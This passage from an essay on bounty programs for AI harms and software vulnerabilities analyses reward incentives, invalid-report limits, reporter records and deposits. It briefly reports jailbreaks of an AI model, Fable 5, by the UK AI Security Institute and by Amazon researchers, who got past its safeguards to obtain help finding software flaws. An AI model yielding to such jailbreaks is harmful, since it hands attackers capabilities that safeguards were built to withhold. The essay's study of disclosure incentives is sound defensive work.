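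If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 330 hours. A team of ten working full time would reach 330 hours in about four days. The figure also assumes that attackers are no better than the bounty hunters, and some testers are clearly better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to sequences of harmful actions, though not to complete long attacks. The institute warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long it took. Still, a company that relied only on the bounty results would have overestimated Fable 5's safeguards.

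### What the payment rules encourage

Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty policy follows the usual rule of rewarding only the first report of a problem, provided the company can fully reproduce it. Suppose rivals report the pharmacist's flaw at an average rate of one every ten days. If she spends three more days on her evidence, the chance that no rival reports it first is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The delay is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of acceptance enough to outweigh this risk, for example from 60% to over 81%. The reproducibility condition discourages rushing, since a thin early report won't earn the bounty.

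The company also decides what counts as the same flaw. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause, which stops reporters from splitting one discovery into many. Engineers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, but it's harder to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness in a model. Anthropic also warns in its policy that it is likely to close reports about one group of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates if a planned overhaul would fix them. The first person to report a real flaw can therefore go unpaid because of plans they had no way of checking beforehand.

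A large prize for passing every question gives reporters a reason to withhold methods that only partly work. Suppose a reporter has a method that works on four of OpenAI's five questions. Submitting it now would earn a discretionary award of, say, $2,000, but OpenAI might then fix the weakness. Even if failure would leave the reporter with nothing, holding out for the $50,000 prize pays more on average if the chance of completing the method is above 4%. In the meantime, a method that defeats most of the test remains usable. The GPT-5 rules gave less reason to wait. A team that could get all ten questions answered using several prompts was guaranteed $10,000 if it was first, so holding out for the $25,000 prize paid more on average only if the chance of success was above 40%.

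A scheme could reduce hoarding by publishing a prize for each level of success and letting reporters claim the difference if they later complete the method. The company would have to give them continued access to the unpatched version, or a fix would make the top prize unreachable. However, partial prizes can lead people to mass-produce submissions, as participants in Generative Red Team 2 began to do with $50 jailbreaks.

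Discretionary awards encourage exaggeration, because reporters don't know what will persuade the company. OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm" from certain agent flaws, which gives reporters an incentive to describe the most alarming consequence that still sounds plausible. Its case-by-case category also favors flaws with an easy fix over those that nobody knows how to fix, even though the latter may be more dangerous.

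Companies and governments can also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, and the cost can far exceed any bounty. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users on June 12 and restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then, it had concluded that the jailbreak was minor because its tests showed that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

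Partly in response, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. OpenAI, by contrast, prefers flaws with discrete remedies.

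Anthropic designed the scale to guide its response and has not tied payments to it. Paying by the score would create two bad incentives. A technique scores zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks if it is already public, so a reporter could raise the payment by leaking it anonymously first. Reviewers also score a jailbreak against the tools available when they assess it. This discourages hoarding, because a finding loses value as other models improve, but it would also let a company save money by reviewing slowly. Leaving out ease of discovery and scoring each report as of the day it arrived would solve both problems.

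### Bias bounties

Bias bounties pay outsiders for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for such programs and found five, all launched by American organizations between 2021 and 2024. Each ran as a contest with a deadline. The prize pools they could identify ranged from $7,000 at Twitter to $24,000 at the US Department of Defense.

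In 2021, Twitter ran a contest that paid people for finding harms in its image-cropping tool. Users had complained that the tool was racially biased, and Twitter had already published its own analysis and partly withdrawn the tool. It gave participants the model and its code, and a week to find further harms. Four judges scored the entries. First place won $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500, and the most innovative and most generalizable entries won $1,000 each.

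The judges compared all the entries after the deadline, so participants gained nothing by submitting early and could use the whole week to improve their evidence. Twitter also knew in advance that it would spend $7,000. But a contest suits a continuing product less well. A person who finds a serious flaw a month before the next contest has a reason to keep quiet until then, and a valid finding can earn nothing because others were better.

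Twitter's scoring formula gave more points to harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for biases against small groups, such as transgender people. Any scheme that multiplies severity by the number of people affected will have this problem. The League also criticized Twitter for keeping the winners' scores private, which prevented others from seeing how the formula worked in practice, and for giving nothing to the users who had raised the original complaint.

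Twitter let participants publish their findings on a set schedule without further permission, as did the Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit that ran a contest in 2022. Twitter had little to lose, because the code was already public and the flaws were already in the news.

### Secrecy and legal protection

The developers of leading models have better reasons for secrecy. A jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and the company may need weeks to block it. Anthropic says it wants itself and its safety partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious actors do. OpenAI invites what it calls trusted biology red-teamers and reviews other applicants. Vetting also limits how many people the company encourages to practice extracting information about biological weapons and how many submissions it must read.

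The restrictions go well beyond dangerous details. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Read literally, it would stop a participant from revealing that OpenAI had rejected a report, or from warning another company whose model had the same weakness. Under Anthropic's more permissive security policy, researchers have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before disclosing a flaw, but they can report similar flaws to other organizations.

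Public claims can also be disputed. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that after one researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Under a confidentiality agreement, outsiders would not have known about the dispute. As a compromise, the essay on safety bounties suggests that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with their reasons and the amounts paid, and remove whatever would help an attacker. It also suggests a test environment where people without credentials could show their ability and earn a place in a private program. Neither idea would require a company to release a working jailbreak.

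Reporters outside a private program also face legal risk, since testing a model for harmful behavior can break its terms of use. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues called on AI developers to adopt broad flaw disclosure programs with this protection. Anthropic's security policy includes such a promise, but with three limits that matter to someone reporting harmful outputs:

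- Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether the person acted in good faith.
- The promise covers research that follows the policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope. Someone who sends a jailbreak to the separate email address can't be sure that it applies.
- Anthropic promises not to take legal action, but says nothing about suspending accounts. For a tester who depends on access to the model, a suspension may be the more likely penalty.

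HackerOne records standard and AI safe harbors in separate fields. In its entry for an older disclosure program that Anthropic has since closed, the standard safe harbor was marked as granted and the AI safe harbor field was blank. The blank may only mean that nobody filled in the field, but good-faith testers shouldn't have to guess whether the AI safe harbor applies.

The policy also forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw. This protects Anthropic from extortion, but reporters have to hand over a finding before they know what it will earn. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws already disclosed, which protects reporters from Anthropic narrowing the scope after reading a report.

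### What Google got for higher rewards

The best evidence on whether larger bounties work comes from conventional software. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied 957 confirmed vulnerabilities that 487 researchers had reported to the program in 2023 and 2024. They compared these with 367 vulnerabilities from two Google programs whose rewards had not changed. They chose a period before AI bug-finding tools became widespread in 2025 and before several competitors raised their own rewards.

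The number of confirmed bugs rose from 35.4 to 48.3 a month (about 37%). The 11% rise in the comparison programs could easily have been chance. To test whether the higher rewards caused the increase, Wang and colleagues fitted trend lines to the months before and after the change and measured the jump between them at July 2024. The estimated jump was ten bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. In another test, two separate trend lines fit the data better than one. This suggests that something changed around that time, but doesn't show what.

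The overall increase also depends on including cloud products. Google moved these into a separate program in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but Tier 0 bugs and exceptionally good reports still increased. A large grant to some of the program's best researchers that December may have hidden part of the effect by drawing them away from their usual work.

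To measure how strongly researchers responded, the study uses the price elasticity of supply:

η = percentage change in bugs per month / percentage change in the average reward paid

An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% higher reward comes with 10% more bugs. The table gives the study's main estimates. The last column, calculated from these estimates, shows the increase in monthly spending per extra bug.

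| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) | Added spending per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) | $17,100 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) | $16,800 |

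The extra bugs cost so much because Google also paid more for the ones it would have received anyway. If a scheme pays a bounty *B* for each of *Q* findings, its spending is *BQ*, and getting one more finding by raising the bounty for everyone costs:

d(*BQ*)/d*Q* = *B*(1 + 1/η)

At an elasticity of 0.21, getting one more finding by raising the bounty costs almost six times the bounty, compared with about 1.7 times at an elasticity of 1.34. This is a good reason to raise rewards only for the kinds of finding that respond strongly to them, as Google mostly did.

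It's less clear which kinds those are. For Tier 0 bugs, the estimated elasticity was 7.24, and the jump in July 2024 was statistically significant, at 2.3 bugs a month. Wang and colleagues consider this the closest they come to causal evidence. But the interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4, and the published shares imply that Google had been getting only about one such bug every three months. High-merit reports also increased sharply, although the interval for their elasticity includes values well below 1. Bugs of high or critical severity responded hardly more than bugs in general. Tier describes the system under attack, merit describes the quality of the report, and severity describes the attack itself, so the study only weakly supports the idea that higher pay brings in reports of more dangerous attacks.

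The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price because it rises when researchers send in better bugs, even if the company's price list stays the same. In the comparison programs, the average rose by 76% although Google had not changed their rewards. The estimates therefore mix the effect of the new prices with the effect of changes in the bugs submitted.

Sridhar and Ng also found a low elasticity in *Hacking for Good* (2021), which used data from many companies' programs on HackerOne. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier observational studies like this one allowed only limited causal conclusions and could not separate valuable bugs from minor ones. The low overall elasticity at Google fits the earlier result, and a HackerOne average could easily hide a strong response among a few valuable types of bugs.

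Researchers who had reported to Google's program before accounted for much of the increase in valuable bugs. They contributed significantly more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after July 2024, while the share of bugs in the middle tier fell by half, which suggests that they moved their effort to better-paid targets. About as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group came from Google's other programs. They may have come from other companies' programs, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss to those companies.

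Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professionals, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental researchers, who come across bugs while using a product. Incidental researchers need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more changes little. If incidental researchers like the pharmacist find most of the everyday harms in AI systems, a scheme would probably get more from a modest guaranteed payment and a simple form than from a higher top prize. A $50,000 bounty makes more sense for universal jailbreaks, which take professionals many hours to find.

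The study counts only vulnerabilities that Google's reviewers confirmed, so it does not show how many extra invalid reports the higher rewards attracted. Most reports to Google lead to no confirmed bug. If a scheme triples its bounty and its reviewers still mistakenly accept the same share of invalid reports, the average payoff from an invalid report also triples.

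## Careless reports and limits based on a reporter's record

A bounty pays for valid reports but not for checking whether a report is valid before sending it. Suppose the pharmacist has ten alarming transcripts and suspects that two of them show a real flaw. She could spend a weekend working out which two, but she would earn the same bounties by sending all ten and leaving that work to the reviewer.

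### Why reporters don't check

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this problem. A reporter spends *t* hours searching for flaws and *s* hours checking the results. The search produces *F*(*t*) findings, of which a share *p* are valid, and the reporter can check *K*(*s*) of them in *s* hours. Both functions have diminishing returns, and for checking this is because reporters start with the easy findings. Reporters discard the findings they discover to be invalid and submit the rest, including any they didn't check. The organization therefore receives *pF*(*t*) valid reports and (1 − *p*)[*F*(*t*) − *K*(*s*)] invalid ones.

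If the bounty is *B* and an hour of the reporter's time is worth *w*, the reporter's utility is:

*U*(reporter) = *BpF*(*t*) − *w*(*t* + *s*)

Checking time *s* appears only in the cost term, so the reporter does best by setting it to zero, whatever the bounty. The reporter searches until the earnings from another hour fall to the value of that hour, where *BpF*′(*t*) = *w*. A higher bounty leads to longer searches, which produce more invalid reports as well as more valid ones.

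The organization gains *G* from each valid report and spends *c* on reading any report:

*U*(organization) = (*G* − *B*)*pF*(*t*) − *c*{*pF*(*t*) + (1 − *p*)[*F*(*t*) − *K*(*s*)]}

Reporters don't pay *c*, so they don't gain the money that more checking would save the organization. The model also leaves out invalid reports that reviewers accept by mistake. These earn a bounty, so a reporter who checks for invalid reports and discards them gives up possible bounties as well as time.

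### Three remedies and the valid reports they cost

Laszka and colleagues compare three ways of getting reporters to check. Under an accuracy threshold, the organization accepts reports only from people whose share of valid reports is at least *r*. Reporters respond with the least checking that keeps them above the line:

*K*(*s*) / *F*(*t*) = (*r* − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*)]

If 20% of a reporter's findings are valid, they must check 75% of their findings to meet a threshold of 50%, and 91% to meet a threshold of 74%. They also search less because each finding brings extra work.

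A rate limit caps the number of reports a person can send in a given period at *L*. Someone with fewer than *L* findings still checks none of them. Someone with a larger number, *F*, checks just enough to get down to *L* by discarding false findings. This takes (*F* − *L*) / (1 − *p*) checks, where *p* is the share of findings that are real. A person who could find more than *L* real flaws has no reason to keep looking after finding *L*.

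Laszka and colleagues call their own proposal a validation reward. An organization could pay a bonus for accuracy, or it could raise the bounty and deduct an amount δ for each invalid report. They analyze the deduction. Reporters then keep checking until an extra hour of it saves them no more in deductions than the hour is worth:

δ(1 − *p*)*K*′(*s*) = *w*

The numerical comparison sets the value of an hour and the cost of a review at 1, the value of a valid report at 10 and the valid share of findings at 20%. Without any remedy, the best bounty for the organization is 2.07, and the table uses that bounty throughout. The gains in the table are the paper's own results, and the report counts follow from its formulas.

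| Remedy | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Valid reports lost | Organization's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.137 | – | – |
| Accuracy threshold of 74% | 0.215 | 0.075 | 24% | 70% |
| Rate limit of 0.2 reports | 0.188 | 0.012 | 34% | 55% |
| Deduction of about 0.17 or more | 0.203 | 0 | 29% | 69% |

All three remedies remove over 90% of the invalid reports, but they also remove between a quarter and a third of the valid ones because they make reporting less profitable. In the same model, the organization can restore the original number of valid reports, without any invalid ones, by raising the bounty by half (to about 3.1) with a deduction of at least 0.26. It is still about twice as well off as with no remedy.

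The rate limit is also the hardest to set. A limit that is slightly too strict suppresses valid reports, and one that is too lenient does nothing. The other two work about equally well over a wide range of settings.

The ranking changes when reporters differ in skill. Laszka and colleagues added a second group who find flaws just as well but check them much more slowly. With each rule at its best setting, the accuracy threshold improved the organization's position by 31%, the rate limit by 13% and the deduction by 52%. The deduction did best because it lets each person check as much as suits them. But it doesn't necessarily make slow checkers careful. A fifth of their findings were real flaws, and at a bounty of 2.07, their best response to a small deduction was to keep sending unchecked findings and pay it. Once the deduction passed about 0.39, they stopped reporting altogether, as they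 did under an accuracy threshold above about 54%. Many people who notice harmful chatbot answers are probably slow checkers, since they have no tools for running a prompt 200 times.

The percentages depend on invented functions, so they matter less than the pattern. There is little real data on how many valid reports are lost. HackerOne told companies that 54% of submissions were invalid before it tightened its rules and around 25% afterwards, but these percentages can't show how many valid reports were also lost.

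### What happened at curl

curl is an open-source program for transferring data, with an estimated 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers who read its security reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures about them. The project started paying bounties through HackerOne in 2019, at roughly $500 for a minor vulnerability and almost $5,000 for a serious one. At one point during the program, Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports, of which the team had confirmed 73, or 15.4%.

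In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled and the confirmed share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports, along with people who had let AI mislead them in less obvious ways. He suspected that the money was a large part of the reason. But HackerOne's figures showed that Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, had seen no meaningful increase over the same four quarters, and Stenberg, in *The pressure*, and the posts around it, admitted that he didn't know why curl fared worse. (The people at Node.js may have seen their own numbers differently, since they complained in January of more than 30 reports in a month and a problem that had been growing for years.)

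The curl team ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, and moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Stenberg preferred ending the bounty to charging reporters a fee. Reports fell, but Stenberg warned in his weekly email of February 12 that it was too early to say why, and some AI-generated junk had already reached the new inbox. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so they went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty.

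The junk reports did not come back. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving by late April at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, but most were now very good. In May the team was getting more than one a day. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 over the whole life of the bounty.

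These events somewhat support the idea that money attracted the careless reports. The change of platform is unlikely to explain why they disappeared, given the return to HackerOne. GitHub still pays for reports, and in July it was still trying to reduce the number of low-effort AI-generated ones.

But AI tools were improving over the same months. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of December 13, 2025, while the bounty was still running, that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. When he asked other projects in April whether they saw the same trend, people from 27 of them said yes. One was Ruby, which had been paying bounties in January. If report quality rose at projects that paid bounties as well as at curl, ending the bounty can't be the main reason reports improved. It may only have driven away people who would soon have had better tools anyway.

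In Laszka and colleagues' model, reporters never search when the bounty is zero, yet curl, with no bounty, received more valid reports than ever. Some came from organizations with other motives. Engineers at Aisle, which makes AI security tools, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year, and Anthropic scans important open-source projects for free. A company that wants to show off its tools has its own reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes. It's less clear who would have a similar motive to search for dangerous medical advice in somebody else's chatbot.

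The team's workload stayed heavy even as the reports improved. At a 5% confirmation rate, the team had to read 20 reports for each real vulnerability, and at 15.5% they read between six and seven. But the reports arrived twice as fast, were much longer, and usually required a fix even when the problem was just an ordinary bug. The maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July, the strictest rate limit possible. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while and knew of no resulting attacks, though he also said it was too early to be sure. In October, a single release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them of high severity, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

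Even good tools can report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% rate isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. Limits aimed at careless reporters would do little here, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing.

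### How platforms use a reporter's record

HackerOne bases its accuracy threshold on a score called Signal, the average of the points a reporter gained or lost on past reports. HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* explains that the platform calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, and leaves out duplicates and reports that reviewers closed as "informative". According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, each program can choose a minimum score between −1.0 and 7.0, based on the previous 365 days.

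A reporter whose record contains only resolved reports (+7 points) and "not applicable" ones (−5) has a Signal of 12*x* − 5, where *x* is the share resolved. The table shows the accuracy each setting requires.

| Required Signal | HackerOne's description | Share that must be resolved |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Excludes only consistently poor records | 33% |
| 0.0 | Long-standing default | 42% |
| 1.0 | Good starting point for new programs | 50% |
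| 3.0 | Only a minority of active researchers score above this | 67% |

The 74% threshold that worked best in Laszka and colleagues' example would correspond to a Signal of about 3.9, which HackerOne considers very restrictive. Most programs set a much lower threshold, so they probably lose fewer valid reports and receive more invalid ones than the organization in the example.

People below the bar get three trial reports in total across all the programs that would otherwise exclude them. If a reviewer accepts any of their reports, on any program, they get all three back. If not, they must wait 90 days after using the last one. This limits the rate of reports but hardly affects good reporters. Someone whose reports are valid half the time has an 88% chance that at least one of three is valid, compared with 14% for someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time.

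Bugcrowd announced blunter measures in 2026. It limits how many unreviewed reports an account with a poor record can have open at once, and it also lists bans for accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports. Read literally, the ban rule ignores accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time would reach the threshold after about 100 submissions, while someone who submits only nine reports, all invalid, would not reach it.

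GitHub has combined a requirement based on a reporter's record with higher pay. Earlier in 2026, it began requiring a working demonstration of every attack and replaced bounties for low-risk findings with merchandise. It also ruled out most cases in which an AI tool misbehaves after a user gives it untrusted content, reasoning that the user chose to trust that content. From July 27, it added a Signal requirement to its public program and created a permanent invitation-only tier with much higher rewards.

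| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the higher tier, a reporter needs one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub says it wants people to earn more by submitting better reports rather than more of them. The higher pay rewards care over the long run, somewhat like a validation reward, because a careless reporter may never meet the Signal requirement. But failed reports don't affect the count of findings needed to qualify, so accuracy matters only through the Signal requirement.

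The gap between the tiers also gives newcomers a reason to hold back their most serious findings. Suppose a newcomer has one critical flaw and seven minor ones. Reporting the critical flaw first earns $10,000, plus $1,000 for each minor flaw at the higher rate, for a total of $17,000. Reporting the minor flaws first earns only $1,750 for them but at least $30,000 for the critical one, for a total of at least $31,750. A rival may report the critical flaw while the newcomer waits, and GitHub may pay a bonus for an outstanding report, but a company could remove the temptation by paying the higher rate for the report that earns someone a place in the higher tier.

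### Newcomers and borrowed records

A record requirement can quickly shut out some newcomers. In *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), Node.js set the minimum Signal at 1.0 and promised that new researchers could continue as usual. It withdrew that promise on February 19, and people without a record now have to contact its security staff through a chat workspace. This extra step may deter all but determined researchers.

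The problem would be worse for AI harms. The pharmacist may send only one report in her life, in which case she would never have the four closed reports that a Signal score requires. She also has little reason to protect a record she doesn't expect to use again. A limit based on past accuracy therefore can't show whether she is careful or make her more careful. For people like her, reviewers have to judge the evidence in the report itself, and a small trial allowance limits the work this takes.

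The allowance for trial reports limits careless reporters only as well as the platform can tell people apart. A careless reporter with one account can send about a dozen trial reports a year on HackerOne, but one with 100 accounts could send over a thousand. Bugcrowd says it has seen people rotate accounts to escape enforcement and spread out their submissions, and use reviewers' feedback to train AI systems. Both companies now require identity checks for bounty programs. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, each person can have only one verified profile and must renew the verification yearly, and anyone who gets somebody else to complete the check risks a permanent ban.

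These checks make it harder to buy an account, but they can't show who did the work. A person with a good record could submit a stranger's findings for a share of the bounty. Under GitHub's two price lists, this arrangement could be worth $20,000 or more on a critical flaw. An experienced reporter could also build up a friend's record, without any deception about identity, by adding the friend's name to reports. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, everyone named as a collaborator on a report receives the full points for its outcome, although they split the bounty. Splitting the points too would close this gap, but members of genuine teams would also receive fewer points.

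Identity checks exclude honest people too. HackerOne's identity-verification partner doesn't support every country's documents, and HackerOne grants no exceptions. A person with evidence against a powerful company may also be unwilling to hand over a passport. HackerOne leaves its unpaid disclosure programs open to people without verified identities. An AI developer could do the same and apply the record requirements only to its paid program.

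### Reviewers decide what goes on the record

A record measures how often reviewers agreed with a reporter, which is the same as accuracy only if the reviewers are right. If a reporter sent only valid reports and reviewers wrongly rejected 60% of them as "not applicable", the reporter's Signal would settle at 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.2, just below HackerOne's default minimum. With a false rejection rate of 20%, it would be 4.6, well above the minimum. A developer that rejects too many valid reports therefore saves money on bounties and reduces the number of people who can report to it or to anyone else on the platform.

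A single wrong decision hurts newcomers most. One wrongly rejected report lowers a reporter's score from 7.0 to 4.6 if they have four resolved reports, but only to 6.7 if they have 40. HackerOne's *Report States* describes a "not applicable" report as one without a valid reproducible issue or demonstrated security implications. A reviewer who tests an intermittent failure only once could apply that label in good faith. Closing the report as "informative" instead would protect the reporter's score, although HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* says it would not restore a trial report. The *Points Guide* from HackenProof, a rival platform, gives two points for informative reports, a small reward for useful work outside a program's scope.

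A report's label sometimes has nothing to do with its quality. Since October 26, the curl team has wanted people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub. If someone sends one through HackerOne, the team asks them to resubmit it and closes the original as informative, so a real vulnerability adds nothing to their HackerOne record. The team publishes its verdicts, including rejections, and invites outsiders to dispute them. That gives a wronged reporter some protection, but an AI developer couldn't publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons this way. It could instead keep a rejection off the reporter's record until they have had a chance to contest it, and move reports from people with poor records down the queue rather than refuse them.

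## Deposits and submission fees

A deposit puts money at risk from the first report, so it restrains people who report only once or keep opening new accounts, which a limit based on past accuracy does not. It works like the deduction for invalid reports that Laszka and colleagues modeled, except that the reporter pays in advance. A company can deduct money only from people it already owes.

### When a report is worth sending

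Suppose a reporter believes that a report has a probability *p* of being valid. If the reviewer upholds it, the reporter receives the bounty *B* and gets the deposit *D* back. If the reviewer rejects it, the reporter loses the deposit. Writing the report costs *c*, which here means the reporter's cost and not the reviewer's. With a false rejection rate *a* and a false acceptance rate *b*, the reporter can expect to earn:

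*p*[(1 − *a*)*B* − *aD*] + (1 − *p*)[*bB* − (1 − *b*)*D*] − *c*

Take a bounty of $1,000, *a* = 20%, *b* = 2% and a writing cost of $5. Without a deposit, a report that its sender knows to be worthless earns $20 on average from reviewers' mistakes, or $15 after the writing cost. The deposit that removes this gain is (*bB* − *c*) / (1 − *b*), or $15.31. For any larger deposit, setting the expected earnings to zero gives the lowest probability at which a report is worth sending:

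*p*\* = [*c* + (1 − *b*)*D* − *bB*] / [(1 − *a* − *b*)(*B* + *D*)]

| Deposit | Worthless report earns | Report with *p* = 50% earns | Certainly valid report earns | Worth sending if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | $405 | $795 | 0% |
| $25 | −$10 | $390 | $790 | 1.2% |
| $100 | −$83 | $346 | $775 | 9.7% |
| $500 | −$475 | $110 | $695 | 41% |
| $1,000 | −$965 | −$185 | $595 | 62% |

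With a $100 deposit, an honest reporter with an even chance of being right expects to lose $59, $49 from the reporter's own errors and $10 from the reviewer's. The report is still well worth sending. But the same deposit deters honest reports that are unlikely to be valid, and the developer may want some of those. If reports have a 5% chance of being valid and each costs $100 to read, the developer spends about $2,500 on reading for each valid report it accepts. That is cheap for a report of a jailbreak that helps people build biological weapons, but expensive for a report of a rude joke.

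The calculation also depends on the reviewer being reasonably accurate. If the reviewer rejects 60% of valid reports, a $100 deposit deters everyone whose chance of being right is below 20%, about twice the previous threshold.

Whether a deposit deters someone also depends on how likely they think their report is to be accepted, and they may be wrong. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a major computer science conference where authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance. The conference accepted about 25%. Suppose a chatbot has convinced someone that their report has a 50% chance of acceptance when the true chance is 5%. They will pay the $100 deposit expecting to make $346, but on average they will lose $40. Repeated losses would probably teach them to be more careful, but many people report only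 once. Deposits should therefore deter people who knowingly send junk in bulk more than people who sincerely believe their reports are good.

The right deposit depends on the bounty and on how easily reviewers make mistakes. With OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak and *b* = 2%, a worthless submission would earn its sender $1,000 on average, and the deposit would have to exceed $1,015. But a fixed set of questions is much harder to pass by accident. If only one worthless submission in 10,000 got through, it would earn $5 on average, just enough to cover the cost of writing it, and OpenAI would hardly need a deposit. A strict standard of evidence can therefore greatly reduce the need for deposits.

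For an unpaid reporter, *B* is zero and the expected payoff becomes:

−*paD* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*D* − *c*

Every term is negative, so even someone who is certain to be right expects to lose $25 with a $100 deposit. The pharmacist might still report because she wants the chatbot fixed. If she has an even chance of being right, the fix has to be worth $12.50 to her to justify reporting without a deposit, and $160 with one. A deposit therefore suits a channel that pays bounties, and complaints from people the system has harmed should stay free. Submitting junk reports through the free channel instead wouldn't earn anyone a bounty.

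### Refunds at Cantina and burned fees at Ethereum

In October 2025, Cantina, a bounty platform for blockchain software, began letting companies require a refundable deposit from reporters, according to its *Changelog* (2025). Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, reporters get the deposit back for valid reports and honest mistakes, including reports that turn out to be out of scope. They lose it for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, exaggerated severity and repeated abuse. Each company sets the amount, and Cantina gives $10 and $100 as examples. Cantina's own bounty program, which offered up to $5,000 and received 287 reports, did not require a deposit.

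The refund greatly reduces how much honest reporters can expect to lose. If reviewers mistake 5% of honest failures for spam, the reporter with an even chance of being right expects to lose about $3 of a $100 deposit instead of $59. The company can then set a deposit high enough to hurt spammers without driving away many honest reporters.

But reviewers now have to judge how much care went into a report as well as whether it is true. If they recognize as spam 90% of the worthless reports they reject, a deposit of about $17 still removes the gain from sending them. If language models make worthless reports look so careful that reviewers recognize only 10%, the deposit has to exceed $153 to do the same. The rule against AI-generated reports would also apply to people who used AI to write up an honest mistake.

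Losing the deposit also makes exaggeration riskier. In the earlier example of a $50 finding presented as a $500 one, suppose that a reporter whose claim is rejected still receives the $50 but loses a $100 deposit. The reporter then gains from exaggerating only if reviewers believe the claim more than 18% of the time. An older version of Cantina's rules stated the narrower aim of discouraging inflated ratings on clearly low-severity findings. That wording would suit AI harms better because reporters would not lose deposits over honest disagreements about severity.

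The Ethereum Foundation runs a bounty program for the Ethereum blockchain and charges every reporter a nonrefundable fee. Before submitting, reporters must "burn" a small amount of ether, the blockchain's currency, by sending it where nobody can recover it. The foundation discards reports that are out of scope or lack a working demonstration without replying, so a person who misunderstood the rules may never find out why their report failed. Problems that somebody else has already reported earn nothing, so a reporter who did careful work but came second also loses the fee.

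With a flat fee *F*, the reporter can expect to earn:

*p*(1 − *a*)*B* + (1 − *p*)*bB* − *F* − *c*

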